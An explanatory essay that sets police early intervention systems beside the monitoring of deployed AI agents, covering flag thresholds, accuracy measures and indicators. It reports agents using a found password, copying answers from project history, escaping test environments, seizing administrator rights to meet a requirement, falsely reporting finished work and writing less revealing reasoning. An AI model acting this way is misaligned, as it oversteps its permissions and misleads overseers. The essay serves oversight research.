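# Early warning systems for misbehaving AI agents in deployment, and lessons from police early intervention systems

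## Early warning systems for police officers and for AI agents

An early warning system for conduct tracks routine signs of behaviour at work and flags cases that look troubling, so that someone can examine them before serious harm occurs. Many American police departments run such systems on their officers. Police now mostly call them early intervention systems (EIS), though older texts use "early warning system". Companies that develop artificial intelligence have begun to build something similar for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a company's software. The police systems are decades older, and researchers have evaluated several of them.

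The case for early intervention systems starts with the fact that a few officers draw a large share of complaints. Newspaper investigations in the early 1990s found that 2 per cent of Kansas City's officers accounted for half of all citizen complaints, and that 11 per cent of Boston's accounted for 61.5 per cent. *Responding to the Problem Police Officer* (Walker, Alpert and Kenney, 2000), the first national study of these systems, cites both figures. A complaint does not prove misconduct, and good police work sometimes draws one. But if a small group of officers causes much of the trouble, a department that identifies them early may be able to prevent some of it.

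### One officer, four components

*Police Early Intervention Systems* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2018) divides an EIS into four components: indicators of performance, a procedure for identifying officers, an intervention, and monitoring afterwards. Its 2014 survey of American agencies collected details of 243 working systems. One can use these figures to follow an imaginary officer through a typical system.

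A patrol officer might receive a complaint in February for swearing at a driver, another in June for handcuffing someone too tightly, and a third in November for a rude remark during a search. The department records each complaint as an indicator, an event it treats as a possible sign of trouble. Of the 243 agencies, 221 count citizen complaints and 216 count uses of non-lethal force. Vehicle accidents and internal investigations are also common indicators.

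Identification is usually a simple count. Software adds up the officer's complaints over a set period and compares the total with a threshold. The most common rule for complaints is three in twelve months, which 51 agencies use. The November complaint brings the officer to three, so the system raises a flag, which means someone should review the case. If the February complaint had come in the previous October, the system would not have raised a flag. The count does not account for whether the complaints were true or how many drivers the officer stopped that year.

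For that reason, nearly two-thirds of the agencies add a second-stage review, in which a person reads the file and judges whether there is a problem. The reviewer is most often the officer's immediate supervisor, who might decide that all three incidents show a short temper, or might attribute them to three angry motorists and close the case.

If the supervisor sees a problem, the agency intervenes. In 89 per cent of the agencies the supervisor can counsel the officer, and most agencies can also send officers for training in subjects such as verbal de-escalation. Two-thirds of the agencies then monitor the officer, most commonly for twelve months, and most of those require a written report on the officer's performance.

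Police Chief Magazine describes a case from Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, in which the department's early intervention system flagged an officer because an unusual number of incidents had ended in injury. A supervisor reviewed the records and concluded that the officer was using force at the right times but performing takedowns badly. After the officer took a refresher course at the academy, injuries from the officer's arrests fell steeply. This is a single case that reflects well on the system, but it shows how advocates intend such systems to work. The flag only identified an unusual number of injuries, and a supervisor had to read the records to find the cause.

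### Why the systems avoid punishment

The officer in Charlotte-Mecklenburg received training and no penalty. Discipline requires a breach of policy that the department can prove. A complaint is sustained only if an investigation finds that it is true and that the conduct violated policy, and many complaints are never sustained. An officer can also use force too often even when each use is within policy. Worden and colleagues write that part of the rationale for early intervention is that performance problems often take forms to which no disciplinary sanction can apply. A department that relies on discipline alone cannot act on these problems until they become provable violations.

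Walker and colleagues explain the older name, "early warning system", in the same way. The system is "early" because the department acts on signs that do not necessarily warrant formal discipline, and it "warns" officers through counselling or training. Departments generally keep participation out of the officer's personnel file, although internal affairs, the unit that investigates officers, usually keeps a separate record.

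Fairness is also a reason not to punish flagged officers, because a flag is essentially a prediction. Samuel Walker has disputed this, arguing that the systems only identify current performance that needs improvement. Worden and colleagues reply, convincingly, that there would be little reason to intervene unless someone expected the poor performance to continue. A department can offer officers help on the basis of a predicted risk, but it cannot hold them accountable for one, as the Council on Criminal Justice's *Early Intervention Systems* (2021) points out.

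In practice, help and punishment are harder to separate. Walker and colleagues describe the strategy as a mix of learning and deterrence, and deterrence works only if officers see a threat of punishment behind the counselling. Worden and colleagues add that being selected may carry an informal stigma, and that officers who have broken no rule could reasonably regard the intervention as an unjustified action against them.

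### How police systems spread

Police early warning systems grew out of frustration with unused records. In 1977 the policing scholar Herman Goldstein observed that supervisors, colleagues and local residents all knew who the problem officers were, and that departments did little about them. Several departments set up early warning systems in the 1970s, but none appears to have lasted. In 1981 the US Commission on Civil Rights became the first official body to recommend such systems. It criticised Houston's police for having the necessary data but not using it effectively.

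Wider attention came after Los Angeles officers beat Rodney King, a Black motorist, in 1991. The Christopher Commission, which investigated the city's police department, named 44 officers with extremely high complaint rates and called them "readily identifiable" from the department's own files. A year later, a similar inquiry into the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department found 62 such deputies. Nearly all were still on patrol, and many were training new recruits.

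Walker and colleagues surveyed local police agencies serving 50,000 people or more in 1998–99. Of the 571 that gave usable answers, 27 per cent had an early warning system and another 11.5 per cent were planning one. Half of the existing systems dated from 1994 or later. Systems were much more common in large agencies, and 62 per cent of those with at least 1,000 officers had one.

By then the federal government was also pressing police departments to adopt EISs. In 1997 the Justice Department required Pittsburgh's police to set up one under a consent decree, a binding, court-enforced agreement to make specific reforms. The systems became a standard part of later decrees, which helped establish them as good practice elsewhere. According to Worden and colleagues' analysis of a federal survey, 40 per cent of agencies serving 50,000 people or more reported having an EIS by 2007. Figures for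 2016 from the Council on Criminal Justice cover different groups of agencies: 12.4 per cent of all American law enforcement agencies had an EIS, compared with 69.3 per cent of local and regional departments with 100 or more officers and 80.5 per cent of those with 500 or more.

Adoption figures like these probably overstate how many agencies have a working system. In 2014, Worden and colleagues followed up with agencies that had reported a system in 2007. Of the 274 that replied, 31 had none. Twelve of those 31 said their earlier answer had been a mistake, and four said their system had never gone into operation. Walker and colleagues also knew of departments that claimed to have a system but had no functioning one. Wide adoption also does not show that the systems work, and the evidence of benefit is weak.

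Federal pressure has eased recently. The Marshall Project (2025), a criminal justice news organisation, reported that in May 2025 the Justice Department began pulling back from reform efforts in eight police agencies and moved to abandon the decrees it had planned for Minneapolis and Louisville. The police news site Police1 reported that more than a dozen finalised decrees were still in place and under review at the time.

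### One agent through the same stages

An AI agent leaves a much fuller record than a police officer does. The record of one whole run, called a trajectory, contains the instructions, the model's written reasoning where available, and each tool call with its result. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that a run to resolve a software problem often takes more than 40 steps, and that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. *Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a tool for finding unexpected behaviour in such records, describes a coding test in which some agents searched a project's stored history for the correct fix and copied it. Their answers were right, so the copying was visible only in the commands they had run.

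Suppose a software firm asks a coding agent to fix a bug. Partway through, the agent lacks permission to open a settings file. It finds an employee's password in a neighbouring folder, uses it, finishes the repair and reports success. The program works, but the trajectory includes the misuse of the password, perhaps at step 23.

A monitor reads that trajectory. It may be a set of written rules, such as a rule that looks for commands touching password files, or a second AI model instructed to look for particular kinds of failure. These two approaches dominate at present, according to *Hodoscope*. The monitor flags anything it finds suspicious. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes an arrangement at AI companies in which human reviewers then examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond.

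Flags may be filtered further before a person sees them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a second stage to remove false alarms, and about 50 trajectories a week reach its researchers for manual review, according to an account of the company's August 2026 risk report at ai.rud.is (2026). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every flag identify the person responsible for the final decision and include the supporting evidence, the available options and the reason a machine cannot settle the matter.

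In the imagined case, the reviewer confirms the misuse. The firm changes the password, narrows the agent's permissions and adds an instruction about credentials. It can then read later runs to see whether the behaviour stops, much as a police department monitors an officer after an intervention.

Evaluators of police and AI warning systems would need to check much the same things. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. For agent monitoring, these evaluators would check whether monitors cover the activity that matters and flag harm reliably, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly. In a police early intervention system, the equivalent checks would cover complaints, thresholds and supervisors.

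### Blocking an act and warning of a pattern

Some safeguards for agents stop a single act as it happens. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company responded by building a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, to recognise attempts to break out of a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The police equivalent is a partner who grabs an officer's arm, which may prevent an injury but does not depend on the officer's past conduct.

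Early warning depends on records of past behavior. A department can learn very little from one complaint of rudeness, but three in a year give it a reason to look into the officer's conduct. Similarly, an agent that opens one file outside its task may have just made a mistake. But if this happens daily, and more often each week, in the same deployment (one model version working with a particular set of instructions, tools, permissions and tasks), the trend would justify finding out why, even if no single run would justify stopping the agent.

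Companies use the term "offline monitoring" for reading an agent's trajectories after it has acted. An early warning system needs this, but offline monitoring can still find problems too late. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in a two-stage sweep and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. It still did not find an incident from January until August. Anthropic was investigating harm already done, whereas a warning would have had to come from less serious signs before the incident, or at least in time to prevent a repetition.

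### Measuring accuracy

Any system that flags people or agents will flag some wrongly and miss others. The Center for Data Science and Public Policy's *SFPD EIS* (2018), a University of Chicago review of San Francisco's police early intervention system (EIS), explains the two errors with an example. An EIS flags 100 officers. Over the next year, 10 of them have an adverse incident, which the review defines as one that investigators found sustained, unjustified or preventable. So do 40 officers the system did not flag.

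Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 10 out of 100, or 10 per cent. Recall is the share of true cases that the system flagged, here 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent. Most flags in the example are wrong, as they were in San Francisco's actual system.

The other two measures require the size of the whole force, which the example leaves out. Suppose it is 2,000 officers:

| | Adverse incident within a year | No adverse incident | Total |
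|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 1,860 | 1,900 |
| Total | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the misconduct occurs, here 50 officers in 2,000, or 2.5 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags, here 90 in 1,950, or about 4.6 per cent. Readers can easily confuse this with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 90 per cent in the same table. A department could therefore truthfully report a low false positive rate even though most of its flags are mistakes.

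The Chicago review uses "efficiency" for precision and "coverage" for recall. In work on AI agents, monitoring coverage usually means the share of agent activity that a monitor reads. That share limits recall. A monitor that reads a random quarter of all trajectories will miss about three-quarters of the bad ones, even if it correctly classifies every trajectory it reads.

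## What is being watched: individual officers, model versions and deployments

An early intervention system singles out individual officers. This makes sense only if some officers have a higher risk of misconduct than colleagues doing similar work, and if that risk stays higher long enough for the department to act on it. If complaints were random, the system would counsel different officers each year who had only been unlucky. Evidence from Los Angeles and Chicago suggests that the differences between officers are real, but smaller and harder to detect than the headline figures imply. For AI agents, the same test helps a company decide what to count as one "individual".

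### More than bad luck

The Christopher Commission's *Report of the Independent Commission* (1991) counted allegations of excessive force or improper tactics against Los Angeles officers from 1986 to 1990. About 1,800 officers had at least one allegation. More than 1,400 of them had only one or two, while 183 had four or more. The 44 "problem officers" had six or more, and one of them had 16.

Luck alone would not have produced 44 such officers. The department employed about 8,450 officers, and the commission's counts imply at most about 4,600 allegations, or 0.54 per officer over the five years. If allegations were random at that rate, the expected number of officers with six or more would have been about 0.2. Assignments may explain part of the gap, since an officer on a busy night shift has far more chances to draw an allegation than one at a desk. The commission also ranked officers on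 a combined total of force reports, shootings and complaints, and 40 of the 44 were in the top 5 per cent, according to excerpts in the Los Angeles Times (1991). The overlap is partly built in, which weakens it as support, because the complaints that put officers among the 44 also count towards the total.

Chance plays a larger part when complaints are scarce. Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, imagine a city with 1,000 officers and five serious complaints, each against a different officer. Half of one per cent of the officers then account for every complaint, although nothing sets them apart from their colleagues. A figure such as Kansas City's, where 2 per cent of officers drew half of the complaints, therefore means little until someone works out what random assignment would have produced. Chalfin and Kaplan did this for 11,283 Chicago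 officers over the five years to September 2017:

| | Share drawn by the top 2 per cent of officers | Share under random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints (16,023) | 14.4% | about 7% |
| Use-of-force complaints (2,566) | 26.2% | about 18% |

Force complaints look much more concentrated than complaints in general, but most of that concentration comes from their rarity. The top 2 per cent of officers were 17.4 times as likely as other officers to draw a force complaint, and random assignment alone would have produced a top 2 per cent that was 11 times as likely. Chalfin and Kaplan divide the first figure by the second and conclude that the top officers are only 1.6 times as likely. That ratio probably understates how much officers differ, since it compares the top group with one formed by chance, but it still shows that a raw share is weak evidence of differences between officers.

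### Whether the risk lasts

Rozema and Schanzenbach (2019), in *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, tested persistence using more than 50,000 civilian allegations against Chicago officers. They compared each officer with others in the same district at the same time, adjusted for age and experience, and moved estimates based on little evidence towards the average. Comparing officers within districts matters because allegations ranged from 0.17 per officer a year in the district with the lowest rate to 0.62 in the district with the highest.

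Rozema and Schanzenbach's most persuasive test uses transfers. If the district caused the allegations, officers who moved would draw them at about the same rate as their new colleagues. In the 2018 working paper that preceded the article, they studied 780 cases of officers entering a new district. The gap between the newcomers and their new colleagues was almost exactly what the newcomers' records from other periods predicted. The slope was 0.98, where 1 means that the whole difference persists after the move and 0 means that none of it does.

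The worst 1 per cent of officers also went on to receive about four times as many off-duty allegations as the average officer, for conduct such as drunk driving and domestic violence. Arrest activity does not explain those allegations, though energetic police work might still contribute to a high allegation rate overall. The same officers generated almost five times the usual number of payouts in civil rights lawsuits. Among the bottom 80 per cent, an officer's allegations did not predict later lawsuits, so allegations are a useful warning almost only for officers near the top of the ranking.

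However, Worden and colleagues found that although a small number of officers in one large police agency accounted for a large fraction of complaints each year, they were mostly different officers each time.

Chalfin and Kaplan's results fall in between. They followed officers whom Chicago hired between 2000 and 2007, and identified the 68 with the most force complaints in their first 18 months. Over the next ten years, 18 of the 68 were in the top tenth of their cohort for force complaints. About seven would be expected by chance, so early complaints help predict later ones, but the other 50 officers did not stay in the top tenth.

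### How much three complaints reveal

A simple model reconciles most of these results. Suppose that every officer has a constant underlying complaint rate, and that the number of complaints in any year varies randomly around it, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The underlying rates differ between officers and follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. Two numbers fix the curve, a shape *a* and a rate *b*, and the average officer's complaint rate is *a*/*b*. For an officer with *k* complaints in *t* years, the best estimate of the underlying rate is then

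(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *t*)

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 2, the average officer receives 0.3 complaints a year. An officer who receives three in one year has an estimated rate of (0.6 + 3) / (2 + 1) = 1.2, which is four times the average but well below the three recorded. In effect, the formula adds two years of average service to the officer's record. If the next year passes without a complaint, the estimate falls to 3.6 / 4 = 0.9.

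These values are close to Chicago's. In Rozema and Schanzenbach's data, the variance of officers' predicted allegations was 21 per cent of the total variance in six-month counts, compared with 20 per cent in the example.

The estimate depends heavily on how much officers differ in risk. If they all have the same risk, three complaints are bad luck and the estimate stays at 0.3. If they differ only a little, with *a* = 6 and *b* = 20, the average is still 0.3 but three complaints raise the estimate only to 9 / 21, or 0.43. The same flag can therefore indicate a fourfold risk in one department and almost no added risk in another, so a department can't interpret its threshold without measuring how much its officers differ.

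The model also accounts for the turnover that Worden and colleagues saw. With the original values, about one officer in 58 reaches three complaints in a given year. Of those who draw exactly three, only about one in seven will reach three again the next year, even though every officer's underlying risk stays the same. The officers with the most complaints can therefore change from year to year even if there are lasting differences between officers. Most flagged officers will also have fewer complaints the next year without any intervention, and evaluators could mistake that drop for an effect of the system.

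### What removing the worst officers would achieve

Even if risk persists, a department may prevent little misconduct by acting only on the officers at the top of the ranking. Chalfin and Kaplan simulated replacing the tenth of officers who drew the most complaints in their first 18 months with officers from the middle fifth of the ranking. Force complaints over the following ten years fell by only 6 per cent, and the published version (2021) puts the reduction at 4 to 6 per cent. Officers at the 90th percentile for early force complaints drew 2.76 complaints each over the decade, against 1.67 for the median officer, so each replacement prevented roughly one complaint in ten years. Selecting officers on five years of records cut later force complaints by 16 per cent, but the department would have had to leave those officers on the street for the five years.

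Rozema and Schanzenbach are more optimistic about targeting a small group, but their figures also imply a modest saving. Replacing Chicago's worst 120 officers with average ones would have saved just over $6 million in payouts between 2009 and 2014. The city was paying about $50 million a year, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Good cop, bad cop* (2019), so the saving is about 2 per cent. The results of a later risk model for Chicago, in *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024), are consistent with this. The top 1 per cent of officers had 6.7 times the average risk, but the top 5 per cent accounted for only 22 per cent of on-duty misconduct.

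Jason Van Dyke, the Chicago officer who shot and killed 17-year-old Laquan McDonald in 2014, was in the worst 3 per cent of officers before the shooting, along with roughly 350 colleagues. Looking closely at a group of that size seems worthwhile, given what he did. But most misconduct will come from officers outside the group, and Chalfin and Kaplan reasonably conclude that early warning systems must work mainly by deterring misconduct and promoting accountability across the force. Their simulation does not include these wider effects.

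### What counts as an individual agent

An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of the individual officer. A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, all with the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to input). If one copy finds a password and uses it without permission, any other copy in the same situation might do the same. Unlike one officer's bad temper, which is hardly evidence about another officer's, an event in one run is therefore evidence about every run of that version.

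OpenAI seems to have followed this logic with an unreleased model that had pursued misaligned actions, meaning actions against its users' or developers' intentions, during internal use. The company took the whole model down for further testing, according to an employee quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. It then replayed some of the deployments in which the model had misbehaved, which a police department cannot do with an officer's encounters. New safeguards added for the replays caught considerably more of the misaligned actions.

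However, the model version alone is too coarse a unit to watch, because risk also varies with the agent's access, instructions, tools and tasks. An agent that cannot open password files cannot misuse their contents, whichever model it runs on. Good conduct in one setting is also weak evidence of good conduct in another. Anthropic reports substantial progress on tests in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail, but its researchers still found concerning behaviour when they tested models in a broad range of other simulated deployments.

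*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents across 1,639 code repositories. Misalignment persisted across adjacent sessions in the same repository, although the cause could be the project, its instructions or the developer. The overall rate of misalignment fell over time, but a growing share of it involved agents violating developers' constraints or inaccurately reporting their own work. These two problems may not have become more common, since the overall rate was falling, but their growing share is a good reason to count each kind of event separately.

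Some agents also keep notes from one run to the next. Their behavior can drift while the model version stays the same, because a bad shortcut the agent writes down in one run may still guide its work in later runs. A deployment that keeps such notes is the closest parallel to an officer with a personal history, and a company should track each deployment's memory separately.

For most purposes, the sensible unit to monitor is one model version in one deployment, but serious events are so rare that a single deployment may show none for months. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. That is fewer than one in 10,000, so 500 runs without an alert are almost no evidence that a deployment is well behaved. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately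 provoke bad behaviour, and these belong in a separate count.

The gamma–Poisson formula offers a compromise between a deployment's own rate and the average for its version, with deployments in place of officers and runs in place of years. Suppose a version's deployments average one event per 1,000 runs, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1,000. A deployment with two events in its first 200 runs has a raw rate of ten per 1,000, but an estimated rate of 3 / 1,200, or 2.5 per 1,000. That estimate is high enough to justify a look but too uncertain to justify much more. After 10,000 runs, the deployment's own record would outweigh the average.

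A new version has no record, so its starting estimate has to come from its predecessors. Anthropic's risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model does something similar by taking into account rare cases in which previous versions actively obscured what they were doing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) goes further and treats egregious misalignment in any frontier model, even another developer's, as evidence about how hard alignment is in general. It also recommends that companies report minor incidents, which would provide more data for these estimates.

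### Before and after a model update

To compare model versions, a company needs to know how many runs it examined as well as how many events it found. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents, gets both by running classifiers on 10 per cent of daily production traffic, about 8,000 trajectories, to measure how common each kind of misbehaviour is. The tool in *Hodoscope* instead splits trajectories into single actions and maps which actions are more common in one group of runs than in another, such as a new model's runs and an old model's.

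Suppose a firm updates the model behind its coding agents and counts confirmed cases of unauthorised access in the 40,000 runs on either side of the change:

| Deployment | Runs before | Events before | Runs after | Events after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | 30,000 | 6 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Broad permissions | 10,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 30 |
| Total | 40,000 | 16 | 40,000 | 32 |

The overall rate has doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8 per 1,000 runs. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the 48 events would have been equally likely to fall before or after the update, and 32 or more would fall after it only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The firm might well blame the new model for the increase.

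But the rate within each deployment is still 0.2 per 1,000 runs with narrow permissions and 1 per 1,000 with broad ones. The total rose because staff moved most of their work to the deployment with broad permissions. Going back to the old model would not bring the total down, but restricting permissions might.

Splitting the data leaves fewer events in each comparison, which reduces statistical power. If events in one deployment rose from 10 to 20 over equal numbers of runs, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 5 per cent of the time. With one event before and two after, the firm would learn almost nothing. It can recover some of the lost power by comparing versions within each deployment and then combining the results.

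The coin-toss calculation also assumes that events are independent, but events involving agents often will not be. One badly written instruction file could cause the same violation in a hundred runs overnight. The firm should count that as one incident with a hundred occurrences. Otherwise, a single mistake in the file will look like overwhelming evidence against the model.

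## Behavioural indicators and the gaps in the records

Counting events correctly helps only if the events are signs of misconduct and someone has recorded them. Police departments have struggled to meet both conditions for decades. Most of the events they count are ambiguous, and research in Chicago shows how much the choice of events affects prediction. An AI agent's log entries are ambiguous too, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered serious incidents they had at first missed.

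### Why complaints and force reports are ambiguous

A force report shows that an officer used force, but not whether a better officer would have avoided it. Chicago's officers are supposed to file a report for everything from an emergency handcuffing to firing a gun, so restraining a violent suspect correctly and tackling a teenager for no good reason each add one report to the count.

Complaints have the same weakness. Worden and colleagues point out that skilled police work sometimes requires force, and that citizens sometimes complain about officers who did their jobs properly. For example, a driver who deserved a ticket may still complain about the officer's tone.

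Complaint records and use-of-force reports are both incomplete. A person who expects nothing to come of a complaint may not make one, and an officer who used force improperly has a reason not to report it. A low count can mean good conduct, a quiet assignment or poor records.

### Sustained complaints and all complaints

Counting only the complaints that investigators sustained would leave very little data in Chicago. Between 2010 and 2018 the city received an average of 2,915 on-duty complaints a year, and investigators sustained 3.1 per cent of them, according to Stoddard and colleagues. That is about 90 sustained complaints a year in a force of more than 12,000 officers. In national studies, the share is usually below 10 per cent.

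The other 97 per cent were not all false. Investigators presume at the start that the officer is innocent, and the evidence has to show that the allegation is more likely true than not. In an excessive-force case, they have to show both that the officer used force and that it was excessive in the circumstances. If the only evidence is the officer's word against the complainant's, a true complaint can easily fail.

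Stoddard and colleagues tested whether unsustained complaints are informative by training one statistical model on all of an officer's past complaints and another on only the sustained ones. Using only sustained complaints cut the ability to predict misconduct by nearly half. They found the same pattern in public data from New York, so it is not specific to Chicago's investigators.

Many departments restrict access to unsustained complaints or destroy them, because an allegation that may be false could damage an officer's career. The concern is reasonable, but the Chicago result shows that protecting officers this way has a serious drawback. The concern is also weaker if a flag leads to help rather than a penalty.

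Stoddard and colleagues summarise their advice as "patterns, not events", and they tested it by comparing two simple rules. One flags every officer with a sustained complaint in the past five years, about 7 per cent of the force. The other flags the same number of officers, choosing those with the most complaints of any kind. Of the roughly 880 officers flagged by each rule, 3 per cent (about 26) had a later sustained complaint under the first rule, compared with 5 per cent (about 44) under the second. Many minor events were therefore a better warning than one proven event, although neither rule was accurate, since more than 800 officers in each group had no later sustained complaint.

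New York's police lawsuits followed the same pattern. Officers with the most past lawsuits were more likely to have a later lawsuit that was expensive for the city than officers who had already had an expensive one.

A model that sorted past events into broad categories, such as complaints about enforcement or low-level uses of force, predicted misconduct nearly as well as one that also included the type of force, the weapon and the outcome of the investigation. A department with limited money would do better to record every event in a few sensible categories than to record only some of them in detail.

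Sustained complaints are still useful as the outcome for a model to predict. When Stoddard and colleagues trained one model to predict all on-duty complaints and another to predict only sustained ones, the first model's risk scores followed officers' arrests and other activity much more closely. In effect, it had partly learned to find busy officers. For on-duty misconduct, it may therefore be best to use all complaints as inputs and sustained complaints as the outcome.

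Worden and colleagues also heard about inadequate indicators, among other problems, in the field. They themselves criticise systems for concentrating on the past year, or even the past three months, and discarding older information that would probably help. Departments may also keep relevant facts in separate files. Of the 1 per cent of Chicago officers with the highest predicted risk of on-duty misconduct, 17.6 per cent were involved in off-duty misconduct over the next two years, 3.7 times the department's average. A supervisor who sees only on-duty complaints might send such an officer for training when the underlying problem is drinking or trauma.

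### Testing for errors in the records

Any model trained on sustained complaints learns from the decisions of investigators, who may make systematic mistakes. Suppose that two officers each commit misconduct in 20 per cent of two-year periods. Investigators sustain a complaint in a quarter of those periods for the first officer, but in only one in twenty for the second, who has influential friends. The records will then show misconduct in 5 per cent of all periods for the first officer and 1 per cent for the second. A model trained on them could rate the first officer as five times as risky, even though both commit misconduct equally often.

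Stoddard and colleagues write this problem as an equation. If *Y* is recorded misconduct, *Y\** is true misconduct and Δ is the error in the record, then a model that uses an officer's characteristics *X* estimates

E[*Y* | *X*] = E[*Y\** | *X*] + E[Δ | *X*]

If the errors average zero and are unrelated to the officer's characteristics, the last term disappears and the errors only add noise. If the errors depend on influence, and something in *X* indicates which officers have it, the model will partly predict influence.

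A change in Chicago made it possible to test how serious this was. From 2017, the number of sustained on-duty complaints and the share of complaints that investigators sustained both rose substantially. Investigators were probably proving more of the true complaints. The department had introduced body-worn cameras during 2016 and 2017, and the city had overhauled the agency that investigates complaints. Worse behaviour by officers is a less likely explanation, since force reports, police shootings and total complaints all fell.

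Stoddard and colleagues trained one model on the earlier records and another on the later, more accurate ones. They then used both to flag officers from their 2017 records and checked which of them committed misconduct afterwards:

| Officers flagged by | Share with later misconduct |
|---|---|
| Both models | 27% |
| The later model only | 22.1% |
| The earlier model only | 6% |
| Average for all officers | 2.9% |

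The earlier records did not reveal a group of officers who were almost as risky as those both models flagged. The earlier model was still useful, because the officers it alone flagged had about twice the average rate of misconduct, and it also flagged many of the riskiest officers.

Better records are the most likely explanation for the later model's advantage. More recent training data could also have helped, but Stoddard and colleagues found no such gap between earlier and later models when they repeated the test for off-duty misconduct. The later model also still did better after they randomly removed some misconduct cases from the later data to give both periods the same base rate. These checks cannot reveal misconduct that nobody reported in either period, and a model trained on either set of records would miss it.

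The same danger arises if a company trains an agent monitor on cases that its reviewers confirmed. The monitor will learn to treat whatever the reviewers tended to overlook as normal.

### Indicators in an agent's actions

The simplest indicator for an agent is a denied permission, which the computer logs when the agent tries to open a file or run a command it has no right to use. Denials are easy to count, but they are about as ambiguous as force reports. An administrator may have set the permissions wrongly, or a careful agent may be checking what it can reach before starting work. Counting denials also misses an agent whose permissions are too broad, because it is never refused. The coding agent imagined earlier, which used an employee's password, might have produced one denial followed by a normal login.

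Repeated denials can also mean that the task is impossible, and agents may take greater risks when they are stuck. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test that led to OpenAI's incident of July 2026. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A company that watches only for bad behaviour would overlook agents' exposure to impossible tasks, and repairing or withdrawing such a task might prevent more trouble than correcting the agent.

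Actions outside the task are closer to misconduct, but identifying them requires knowing what the task allowed. Fixing a fault in one file often requires a change in another, and many instructions are vague about where the work ends. In *Hodoscope*, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent looked up the correct answer in a project's stored history. The model called this "a routine investigation step", which such lookups often are. It recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing this way of cheating.

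This indicator also misses misconduct within the task, such as when an agent asked to update a set of tests makes them easier to pass. In other cases the result is what the instructions required and only the method is wrong. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to set the last-updated time of a social media post to a particular value, although the interface had no such setting. The agent obtained administrator rights over its environment and changed the time. A check of the finished post would have found nothing wrong, and the training process rewarded the agent.

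False reports of completed work should be easier to verify, since a monitor can compare the agent's final message with the log. A report that all tests passed is suspect if the log contains no test run. Some mismatches are innocent, because a tool may have returned a misleading success message or the environment may have reset after the agent did the work. The comparison also misses improper work that is reported accurately, since an agent that copied the answer can truthfully say that the program now works.

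These behaviours occur in ordinary use, though not often. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, and the news site AINews reports that the most common kinds of misalignment found were circumventing restrictions, deception and concealed uncertainty. Each affected less than 1 per cent of traffic.

At such rates, faults in the surrounding software can easily hide the signal. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents for an audit and ran them through an early-stage agent system with known defects in how its parts fitted together. Over 220 runs, the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones. They produced 10,210 findings of marginal severity, mostly from recurring faults, and 243 critical ones.

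Boston and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) to measure how much an indicator varies between runs. The coefficient was 0.02 for monitors that checked a single run, because a fixed defect triggered them almost equally in every run. It was 1.25 for monitors that compared runs, and 24 per cent of their findings were critical. This was a synthetic test of one early-stage system with known defects, so the numbers will not apply to other systems. But an indicator that fires at the same rate in every run probably reflects the software, which a company should repair before blaming the agent.

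### Reports from users and from the model itself

User reports are the nearest equivalent to citizen complaints. They record dissatisfaction, which may come from misconduct, an honest mistake or a badly worded request. Users also mainly see the result. Someone who receives a working program has little reason to read the commands that produced it, and some agents work for hours with no user watching. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported better results from its monitors than from employees raising concerns. The Chicago findings are still a reason to keep unconfirmed user reports. Ten of them about one deployment might be a better warning than a single confirmed report, though no one seems to have tested this for agents.

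Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and police departments have no equivalent record. This text may reveal why an agent opened a file when the action alone looks harmless. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Charnock and colleagues cite a result from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which access to the reasoning raised the average share of bad behaviour that monitors caught from 52 to 80 per cent.

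A model may also write about misconduct to reject it. During OpenAI's July incident, some agents came across the unauthorised message board, wrote that the others were hacking and refused to take part. A monitor that searched for talk of hacking would have flagged them along with the participants. A monitor can also miss misconduct, because a model need not write down everything that influences it. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, so the text may become less informative as models improve. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that different training procedures, different data or larger models could all weaken this indicator. A developer can also spoil it by training a model against it.

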